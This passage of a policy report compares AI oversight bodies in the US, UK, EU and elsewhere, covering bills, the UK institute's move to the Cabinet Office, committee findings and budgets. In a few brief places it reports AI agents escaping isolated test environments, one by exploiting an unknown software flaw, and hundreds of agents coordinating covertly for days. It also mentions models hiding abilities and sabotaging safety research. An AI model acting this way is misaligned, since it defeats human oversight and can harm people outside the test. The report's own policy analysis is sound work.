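Congress could settle the center's position by law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress, at least in draft, on December 4. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their rules. Some White House officials instead want federal law to displace state AI laws. According to Axios, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council has worked toward this.

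The last column of the table is an inference from each proposal's powers.

| Proposal | Backing | Distinctive features | Likely effect on the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards | Its tests and voluntary guidance would matter more, because the regulator would need some basis for calling a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Testing would become a condition of release, which would need far more testers than the center has |
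| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for harm that models do to third parties without their developers intending it; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Permanent access would replace voluntary agreements |

These differences would have mattered in the cases of 2026. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not have released a covered model while officials were still waiting for access to it. Evaluators placed inside companies under the SAFE AI Act might have noticed OpenAI's agents escaping their test in July, before any release, when an approval rule would not yet have applied. The FRONTIER Act would leave more to the judgment of the regulator's head, which makes it flexible but also easier for a reluctant administration to ignore.

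Putting the regulator in Commerce would be practical because the center and NIST are already there, and moving a few dozen testers within the department is much easier than building a new agency around them. But a commerce secretary's main job is to help American business, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time. A regulator there would have a basis in statute, but it wouldn't necessarily be any freer than the center is now to publish an embarrassing result.

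Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A separate department could take over AI testing from officials whose job is to promote industry, but the president could still fire its secretary at will, as he can Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

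None of these proposals can become law quickly. Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, making strong legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, the first evaluators would probably arrive at the companies in the fall of 2028, and until then the center would still have to ask for access.

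## The UK institute moves to the center of government, 2025 to 2026

The British institute, like the American center, dropped "safety" from its name and then moved closer to the head of government. Britain made these changes more openly, in that ministers announced each one and two government press releases from July 2026 describe most of the new lines of responsibility.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

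At first, only the institute's name changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on February 24, 2025, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better described "the priorities they have always focussed on". He listed these as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that the institute's work did not center on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

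The word "always" was an exaggeration, because the institute's founding paper of 2023 listed harm to society as one of four areas for early tests and gave biased output as an example. Kyle wrote that his ministry dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. That assurance lapsed 17 months later, when the government abolished the ministry.

Kyle added more to the institute's work than he dropped. A new criminal misuse team would study crime and security threats with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. It promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and did so in its later work on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

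Kyle also kept loss of control on the institute's agenda, the subject that best fits its old name. He cited the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The research program changed little. The institute continued to test safeguards, look for models that hide their abilities and check whether models would sabotage safety research. Bias is the one part of the 2023 plan that seems to have disappeared. The new name probably helped relations with Washington, where the Trump administration disliked the word "safety", more than it changed the testers' daily work.

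### The AI bill that never reached Parliament

The Labour government had also used the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation, to promise a law placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day.

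Ministers never introduced the bill, so the plans for compulsory testing before release and for a more independent institute lapsed.

By the fall of 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan was arguing that Britain hardly needed a new law. At the Labour Party conference, he claimed that the country had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

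This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that isn't a ban on training. Copyright law is also hard to apply to models trained abroad. Breese cites Getty Images, which dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The models that the institute worries about come mostly from American and Chinese companies, and people in Britain can use many of them wherever they were trained.

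### The end of the science ministry

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, published on July 22, shows that the department's work went to three places. The first news report, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), published a day earlier, described a merger with the business department.

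| New home | What it took over |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation, from basic research to support for growing companies |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service |

The Cabinet Office coordinates the rest of the government. Burnham combined its core functions with his own staff at 10 Downing Street to form a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the institute moved into that office.

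The institute moved but kept its name and testing program, and it did not have to merge with another body. On November 30, its website still described it as part of the abolished ministry. Three days after the fact sheet came out, agents in one of the institute's cyber tests began acting against real people, so its new host had to deal with an accident almost immediately.

In *Machinery of Government changes*, officials wrote that the Cabinet Office would lead on AI adoption across the civil service because the change was urgent. "To deliver this step change", it would take over AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the institute. Officials gave no separate reason for moving the institute. The main benefit may turn out to be that warnings reach the prime minister faster, but they did not cite this as a reason.

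### Who answers to whom

Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance. Vallance had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic and science minister until that month. The table, based mainly on the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), shows the lines of responsibility.

| Person or body | Main job | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
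| Patrick Vallance | Chairs the AI Taskforce | The prime minister, directly |
| Kanishka Narayan | Leads the Taskforce as AI minister and attends cabinet | The prime minister |
| AI Taskforce | Directs and carries out AI strategy, and spreads AI through the public sector | Narayan and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is the most senior civil servant |
| AI Security Institute | Tests models and advises the government | The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with Narayan reporting to Parliament on its work |

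Neither of the July announcements puts the institute under the Taskforce. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) gives the same reporting lines and also treats the institute's move as a separate change. The Taskforce's leadership is slightly odd, because Vallance chairs it but can go to the prime minister without going through the minister who leads it. This should work as long as he and the minister agree.

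Promoting AI and judging its risks now share a chain of command. Narayan leads the body meant to spread AI through public services, and he also speaks for the body that looks for its risks. He has a second post in the business department, according to a September letter to him from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

The old ministry had a similar conflict, since the science secretary was responsible for both AI adoption and the institute. But that secretary also oversaw research funding, telecoms and much else. The Taskforce concentrates on AI, and the Cabinet Office defined its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, with no mention of risk.

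The government compared the AI Taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, as Rishi Sunak's government had done with its own AI taskforce in 2023. Unlike the AI Taskforce, though, the Vaccine Taskforce had a separate check on its work. It bought vaccines, and an independent regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decided whether they were safe enough to use.

Suppose the Taskforce wants every hospital to use a certain model and the institute finds that the model's safeguards are easy to get around. Both would take the problem to Narayan, who could stop the rollout the same day. Stopping it would take longer if the two bodies belonged to different ministries. He could also let the rollout go ahead, and the public might never learn of the finding, because no law requires the institute to publish it.

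The institute and the Taskforce also share an adviser. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She left both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives the Taskforce an adviser who understands the dangers, but one of the institute's leaders now helps to shape the strategy whose risks the institute may have to assess.

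Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, raised further concern in Parliament when he took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what would stop valuable information from leaking. Clifford's case concerns ARIA, not the institute, but Britain has few people with this kind of expertise, and both the government and the companies whose models it tests want to hire them.

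### Objections in Parliament

The House of Lords took up the changes on July 22 through an urgent question, in which a minister answers at short notice. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers pressed the new government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. The Taskforce announcement two days later partly answered the question about strategy but gave no budget.

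In October Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the Lords' procedures could keep up with the speed of AI, and whether the House might try a regular session of questions on the subject. Lord Ponsonby, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied that peers could already use topical questions and other procedures, and that there were no plans for a regular session (Nagaraju and Ponsonby, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Peers do have plenty of ways to ask about AI, but most depend on a peer noticing a problem first. A regular session would make ministers account for the institute even when nothing had gone wrong in public.

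MPs complained about the transition. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported in August that a committee wanted the government to confirm its plans for science as soon as possible. On September 15, Onwurah's committee questioned six witnesses about the abolition. They came from think tanks, the Royal Society, a science campaign group and an association for start-ups, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). None represented an organization devoted to AI safety.

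The move also made it less clear which committee should oversee the institute. Most Commons committees monitor a particular ministry, and Onwurah's had monitored the one that Burnham abolished. The Cabinet Office normally answers to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which also covers the civil service and the constitution. The business committee published the most detailed report on AI safety that fall, but its ministry doesn't host the institute. Three committees can therefore claim an interest in the institute, but none has it as a main responsibility.

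### The October measures

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on September 7, described what AI agents had done that summer in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant them to have.

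Narayan wrote that good monitoring and existing security advice "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also wrote that the affected organizations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. Together, these statements suggest that the people running the agents had more to fix than the victims did.

Most of the measures that the government announced on October 12 deal with the victims' side. The Cabinet Office said it would consider several of them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. It would:

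- look at how organizations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses
- explore better protection for essential services against AI-related risks, including agents that evade human oversight
- work out, with the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute, how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents
- support the new field of AI verification, which checks companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems

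Most of these were promises to conduct studies. The government had already made more progress with its own use of AI. In two pilots, frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and the Cabinet Office planned to extend the program.

The bill is mainly about the organizations that attackers target. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centers and companies that manage other organizations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The bill doesn't cover government services, but ministers plan an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether it should.

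If an escaped agent broke into a hospital's records, for example, the hospital would have to report the attack. Under the bill, the company running the agent would probably not have to, unless it also ran a data center or IT service that the rules covered. Most near misses happen inside AI companies, where an agent escapes a test and someone stops it before it does any damage. A reporting rule that applied only to hospitals and utilities would miss nearly all of them.

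Narayan used stronger language in a speech that day, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" and telling companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little without anyone enforcing them. He concluded that laws need expert institutions to support them, and praised the institute's more than 100 technical experts.

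The comparison also weakens the government's position. The law allowed the inspectors of 1833 to enter a mill without the owner's consent, though there were too few of them. Britain now has the experts, but no law gives them a similar right of entry.

That afternoon the institute published nonbinding technical guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Narayan presented it as the start of the institute's work to shape international standards.

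### Ten gaps and five remedies

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour MP Liam Byrne, published its report on AI safety on November 18. The committee includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The table lists the ten gaps it found in British arrangements and, for each, the closest offer ministers made in their announcements of October 12 and November 30.

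| Gap | Closest offer from ministers |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | None |
| No legal power to get access to models | Voluntary testing by the institute |
| No independent check on safety claims | Support for AI verification, with details to follow |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Voluntary guidance from the institute |
| No duty to show evidence of safety before release | Voluntary testing by the institute |
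| No compulsory incident reporting | A look at reporting under the cyber bill |
| No power to stop a release | A request not to release systems that companies can't control |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A principle that AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors |
| Weak liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | A request that companies listen to their scientists |

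Incident reporting was the only area where ministers were openly considering a legal duty that addressed the gap, and it was unclear whether that duty would apply to AI companies.

The committee thought no single law would be enough. It proposed five approaches that might have to be combined: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

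The committee's case for these rules was partly economic. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labor productivity growth, and argued that people won't use AI widely unless they trust it. The government has made a similar argument since 2023, but the committee concluded from it that Britain needs legal duties.

The committee also wanted ministers to decide how much risk society should accept and to answer to Parliament for that decision, with the institute supplying evidence. This division is sensible because a test can show how likely a model is to help an attacker, but not how much danger is worth accepting for the model's benefits. The committee still expected the voluntary system to matter and wanted the government to protect the institute's access to talent.

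### The letter of November 29

The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham on November 29. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

In the first passage, the directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. "How far this goes is highly uncertain", they added. They didn't know whether AI would become able to build more capable AI without human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

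In the second passage, the directors concluded that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer about safety methods, which they said had "significant limitations" and no reliable proof of working on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported.

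This last point may be the most useful for policy because it doesn't depend on forecasting when a much stronger model will arrive. If nobody can show that today's methods will control such a model, a government has a reason to ask for evidence before its release.

Some of the uncertainty disappeared as the message spread. Burnham told the committee that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months". In the statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". A news agency story that day was headlined *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026). Burnham had quoted the directors' doubts accurately, but people who read only the headline would think the tipping point had already arrived.

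Burnham also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He suspected that AI tools had helped with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigators were still examining. These attacks are a reason to improve defenses now, but they are evidence of criminals using AI, not of people losing control of it. Some of the increase could also come from victims getting better at recognizing AI's role.

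The letter is the best evidence so far that the move to the center helped the institute. Its directors could get a warning to the prime minister on a Sunday, and he read it out in Parliament on Monday. The letter is weaker evidence that the institute can speak freely, because the warning supported what Burnham wanted to do. He had already decided to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter, and he said he had taken considerable advice before speaking. A better test would be a letter that criticized one of the government's own AI projects.

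### A cabinet committee, but no new law

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the independent experts he wanted under the Manchester Compact might work inside AI companies. The same day he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who can make decisions for the whole cabinet.

A committee like this makes sense after July, since three ministries now share responsibility for AI strategy, science and online safety. It would also be a good place to settle a dispute between the Taskforce and the institute. But Burnham gave it the same double purpose as the rest of the new structure, to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely, so ministers rather than independent officials would still weigh the opportunities against safety.

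Burnham's priorities changed quickly. Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that he had previously said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all. Khan also pointed out that "principles are not laws", and within a week the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made clear that the government wasn't planning to make independent checks compulsory in British law.

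On December 6 Reynolds told the BBC that he opposed legislation requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so Britain could lose access to new technology if it passed such a law alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

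Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union, and a company that disliked British rules could launch there late or not at all. British businesses would then lose a useful tool, and the institute might lose its current early access.

But the voluntary system hasn't guaranteed access either, as the White House's request in September showed. The EU will be a better test of Reynolds's argument, because its AI Office can now demand access. If companies keep selling their newest models in Europe, it will be harder to claim that a similar British law would drive them away, though Britain would still have less to offer them.

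### Statutory footing

The AI Security Institute has no statutory basis. It describes itself as a "directorate", meaning a division of a ministry, and has no legal existence apart from its host. Burnham could therefore move it without a vote.

The cyber bill, as ministers have described it, wouldn't change this. The institute would supply evidence to help officials decide whether the rules for autonomous AI need strengthening, perhaps through a statutory code of practice, which would have legal force without giving the institute any. The National Cyber Security Centre, its partner in this work, is better protected because it belongs to GCHQ, whose functions Parliament set out in the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

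Some caution about giving the institute more power is reasonable, because companies may share less with testers who could later punish them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

But Parliament could protect the institute without giving it any power over companies. A short act could establish it, require good reasons for dismissing its directors and oblige it to report to Parliament every year, including on any findings that ministers had asked it to withhold. Reynolds's objection wouldn't apply, because the act would impose no duties on OpenAI or Anthropic. But it also wouldn't give the institute access to unreleased models, so a government that wanted to protect its testers and guarantee them access would need a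 second, more difficult law.

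## Budgets and staff compared

In a November 2026 story published by ABC News, the Associated Press reported that the US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That ratio is about right for their regular budgets, but both also have other funding.

In May 2026 DSIT, the science ministry that then hosted the British institute, planned for it to spend £60 million on research and development in 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026). That was £9 million, or 13%, less than the year before. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, eight times the American sum.

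The cut followed from the government's 2025 spending review, which set budgets for several years. The institute's share was £240 million of the £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year. Ministers seem to have planned a flat budget, which inflation would slowly shrink.

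Ministers changed their minds in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the sum but not the period it covers. If ministers spread it over the three financial years from 2027–28, the institute would have about £100 million a year.

The American figure is a little too low. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the center to grow, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. By that count, the center's budget is nearly a fifth of the British one. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027.

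Staff numbers are a better measure of the EU AI Office than its budget. Agence Europe reported 140 staff in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The table's sums for Canada, Australia, Singapore and India come from their governments' announcements. The Singaporean and Indian sums predate the institutes and also cover other work.

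| Body | Latest sum | Annual or multi-year | Staff | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £60 million, before the extra £120 million | Annual | More than 100 technical staff | 2026–27 plan and 2026 annual report, DSIT |
| US center | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Annual | Around a dozen in 2024 | Fiscal 2026, ABC News and IFP; staff from Araujo and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Annual | 140, with 38 more on the way | 2026, Agence Europe and Fortune |
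| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, so C$10 million a year | A small office, with research done elsewhere | 2024, Canadian government |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Multi-year | A team in the industry department | 2025, Australian government |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre | Multi-year | The center's researchers | 2022, Singaporean government |
| India | ₹205 million (a little over $2 million) for "safe and trusted AI" | Five years, so ₹41 million a year | Mostly employees of partner institutions | 2024, Indian government |
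| Japan | Part of the budget of its host, the IPA | Follows the host | Employed by the IPA | Founding arrangement, 2024 |
| South Korea | Part of the budget of its host, ETRI | Follows the host | Employed by ETRI | Founding arrangement, 2024 |
| France | Part of the budgets of its four members | Follows the members | Employed by the members | Founding arrangement, 2025 |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

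A federated or hosted institute can have more resources than its own accounts show. For example, a French engineer who spends half the year testing models for INESIA may appear only in the accounts of the national cybersecurity agency. A country can also overstate such an institute's resources by counting everyone who might help.

The US center also has some support that its own budget doesn't show. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more. The center can draw on the expertise of colleagues whose work is funded by the other $45 million. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders also have wide discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories. They could enlarge the center without waiting for Congress, but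 another laboratory would lose that money.

Governments often budget for computing separately from salaries. In 2023 the British government promised its institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of national supercomputers. The 2025 spending review separately funded a twentyfold expansion of that resource. The £60 million therefore probably understates the resources available to the institute, but adding the full cost of the supercomputers would be wrong because other researchers share them.

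The British £60 million also covers more than testing. The AI Security Institute has committed more than £15 million, spread over multiple years, to grants for outside researchers. DSIT presented its research figures to Parliament as context, not as a firm spending commitment.

Staff numbers have the same problem. The European Commission includes lawyers and administrative assistants in the AI Office's total. It is fairer to compare the roughly 40 people in the office's AI safety unit with the British institute's 100 technical staff, and on that basis the AI Office looks like a much smaller testing body.

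In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people. The 38 people reported the following July may be some of those 53, so adding both numbers to the 140 could count people twice and exaggerate the office's growth.

### What is in the £500 million

On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had "put another £500 million" behind three things: testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It gave no breakdown. But the Treasury had published most of the parts in October, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported two more:

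- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new laboratory
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a center that finds weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defense
- £40 million for a unit that detects and responds to rogue AI agents
- £24 million for cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and local authorities

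These add up to £479 million, which suggests they are the main parts of the £500 million. Without biosecurity the total would be only £314 million, so the £500 million probably includes it, even though the prime minister's description leaves it out.

The institute therefore gets about 24% of the £500 million. The hospitals, schools and councils, which take up a third of the description, get about 5%. Someone who compared the whole £500 million with the US center's $10 million would wrongly conclude that Britain was outspending the United States on testing by more than 60 to 1.

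The same £120 million is also part of a larger package, which Koopman reported as more than £700 million, including support for British technology firms. The institute's share of that total falls to about 17%. The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million came on top of £200 million from the last spending review, but that review had given the institute alone £240 million, so the £200 million must refer to something else.

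### Pay and turnover

Government testers compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Special hiring rules allow the center to pay more, and IFP argues that it would have to do so for senior researchers to compete with industry.

The EU AI Office has similar trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this to low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent the member states among its staff. That pressure is unique to the EU and can rule out the best candidate for a job even when the salary is acceptable. Unfilled posts matter because the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

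Britain's AI Security Institute recruits partly by promising influence. It called itself the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind and offered "direct lines to No. 10" in an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The approach seems to work, since the institute has grown from about two dozen researchers to more than 100 technical staff in under three years. It may work less well if ministers ignore the researchers' findings.

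The US center struggles more to make that offer. The Associated Press reported that staff had left the center, and two directors left within four months in 2026. Losing three people from a team of 20 could remove everyone who knows how to run a particular test, while an institute of 100 would probably have a replacement. Transformer argues that giving the center a basis in law would make it more stable and might attract more talent. This seems right, and it would be much cheaper than matching the companies' salaries.

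### What the companies contribute

Even a well-funded institute needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. The EU also relied on goodwill at first, when Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe.

Companies have also begun to contribute computing. OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, which can be spent on using the companies' models but not on salaries. The credits' face value could be twice the laboratory's £100 million in public funding. Providing them probably costs the companies much less than £200 million, because the price of using a model normally includes a profit.

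This laboratory is separate from the institute and will use AI to detect biological threats, so the conflict of interest is fairly mild. The conflict would be much worse if the institute accepted credits on that scale from companies whose models it evaluates. A company could then punish an unwelcome report by letting the credits run out, without breaking any agreement on access.

The EPIC Act, a proposal in Congress, raises the same concern in the United States. It would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including the center. IFP favors it because a foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships more flexibly than an agency can. But if companies paid for the fellowships, some of the people testing their models would owe their jobs to those companies. Government funding would avoid this conflict of interest. The Associated Press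 reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### What each budget can buy

IFP's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how many people a budget can support. They put the cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other indirect costs. Adding 10% for further overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing, brings the cost to about $450,000 per person.

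- **$10 million** pays for about 22 people. They can examine a few important models closely, but a long investigation of one would delay the others.
- **$27 million** pays for about 60. IFP thinks a center of roughly this size could run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, with little time for industry or foreign partners.
- **$84 million** pays for about 185. IFP estimates that this would cover everything the Trump administration's action plan asks of the center, including frequent testing and work with intelligence agencies.

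The $84 million is close to the British institute's $80 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That figure looks too high. Federal spending is about $7 trillion, roughly four times British public spending, so the matching sum would be nearer $320 million.

In this model, a $10 million center has less than $700,000 a year for computing. That pays for a lot of testing. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at a cyber range, each using the British limit of 100 million tokens, would cost $10,000. Staff are the main constraint on this kind of testing, because experts have to build the range, improve the agent's tools and read what it did. Computing matters more for testers who want to retrain models or run the largest open-weight ones on their own machines.

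The British institute's record gives some idea of how many models a large team can test. According to the annual report (DSIT 2026), it had tested 16 by November 2024, the end of its first year, and more than 30 by July 2026, which averages about 11 a year. The pace seems to have slowed after the first year, even though the institute had several times as many researchers, probably because agents take longer to test than chatbots and many of the new staff do other research. Dividing the budget by the number of models would therefore give a misleading price per test.

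The US center has a much smaller budget than the British institute, but has published work on at least eight Chinese models since September 2025. It has tested more models than that, because it also tests American ones, but some of its assessments were narrower than a full British evaluation.

Congress has not settled how large the center should be. In the summer of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment.

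A country with Canada's budget of C$10 million a year can't realistically test every frontier model before release. At American costs, that sum would pay for about 16 people, and Canada also has to fund outside research from it. A team of that size can still do useful work on a narrower subject, such as how well safeguards work in its country's languages, and rely on larger institutes for the rest.

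## Arguments for one oversight body and for several

A government has to decide how many bodies will share its money and experts for AI oversight. In September 2026, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, favoured one body when it called for an AI law and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates them. Under its proposal, the new regulator could pull systems off the market, and high-risk systems would need prior approval, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments from ministers, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

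In the United States, the sponsors of the three bills before Congress also want one regulator for frontier models. They include Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who wrote the draft SAFE AI Act. By contrast, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (March 2026) advises Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards rather than set up a new federal agency to write AI rules. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses that advice.

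The White House opposes a central regulator in law but already makes central decisions without one. By December, the administration's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They think Senator Schiff's bill, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

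The disagreement is partly about what AI resembles. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records a February hearing at which Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines. She said that both can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, replied that AI might be closer to electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate where people use it.

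A frontier model is like a drug because one company makes it and sells much the same product everywhere. A bank's use of that model to assess loans is more like a use of electricity. A government might therefore want one body to oversee models and several to oversee their uses, which is roughly how the EU divides the work.

### The case for one body

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and governments that spread them thinly may end up with no team able to do it. Poland's government used this argument when it planned a single new authority to enforce the EU's AI Act. According to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), the government said in its impact assessment that it would be wasteful for every regulator to build its own AI team, and that the regulators would bid against each other for the same few specialists. Only Lithuania had also chosen a single authority, while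 France planned to involve 14 bodies.

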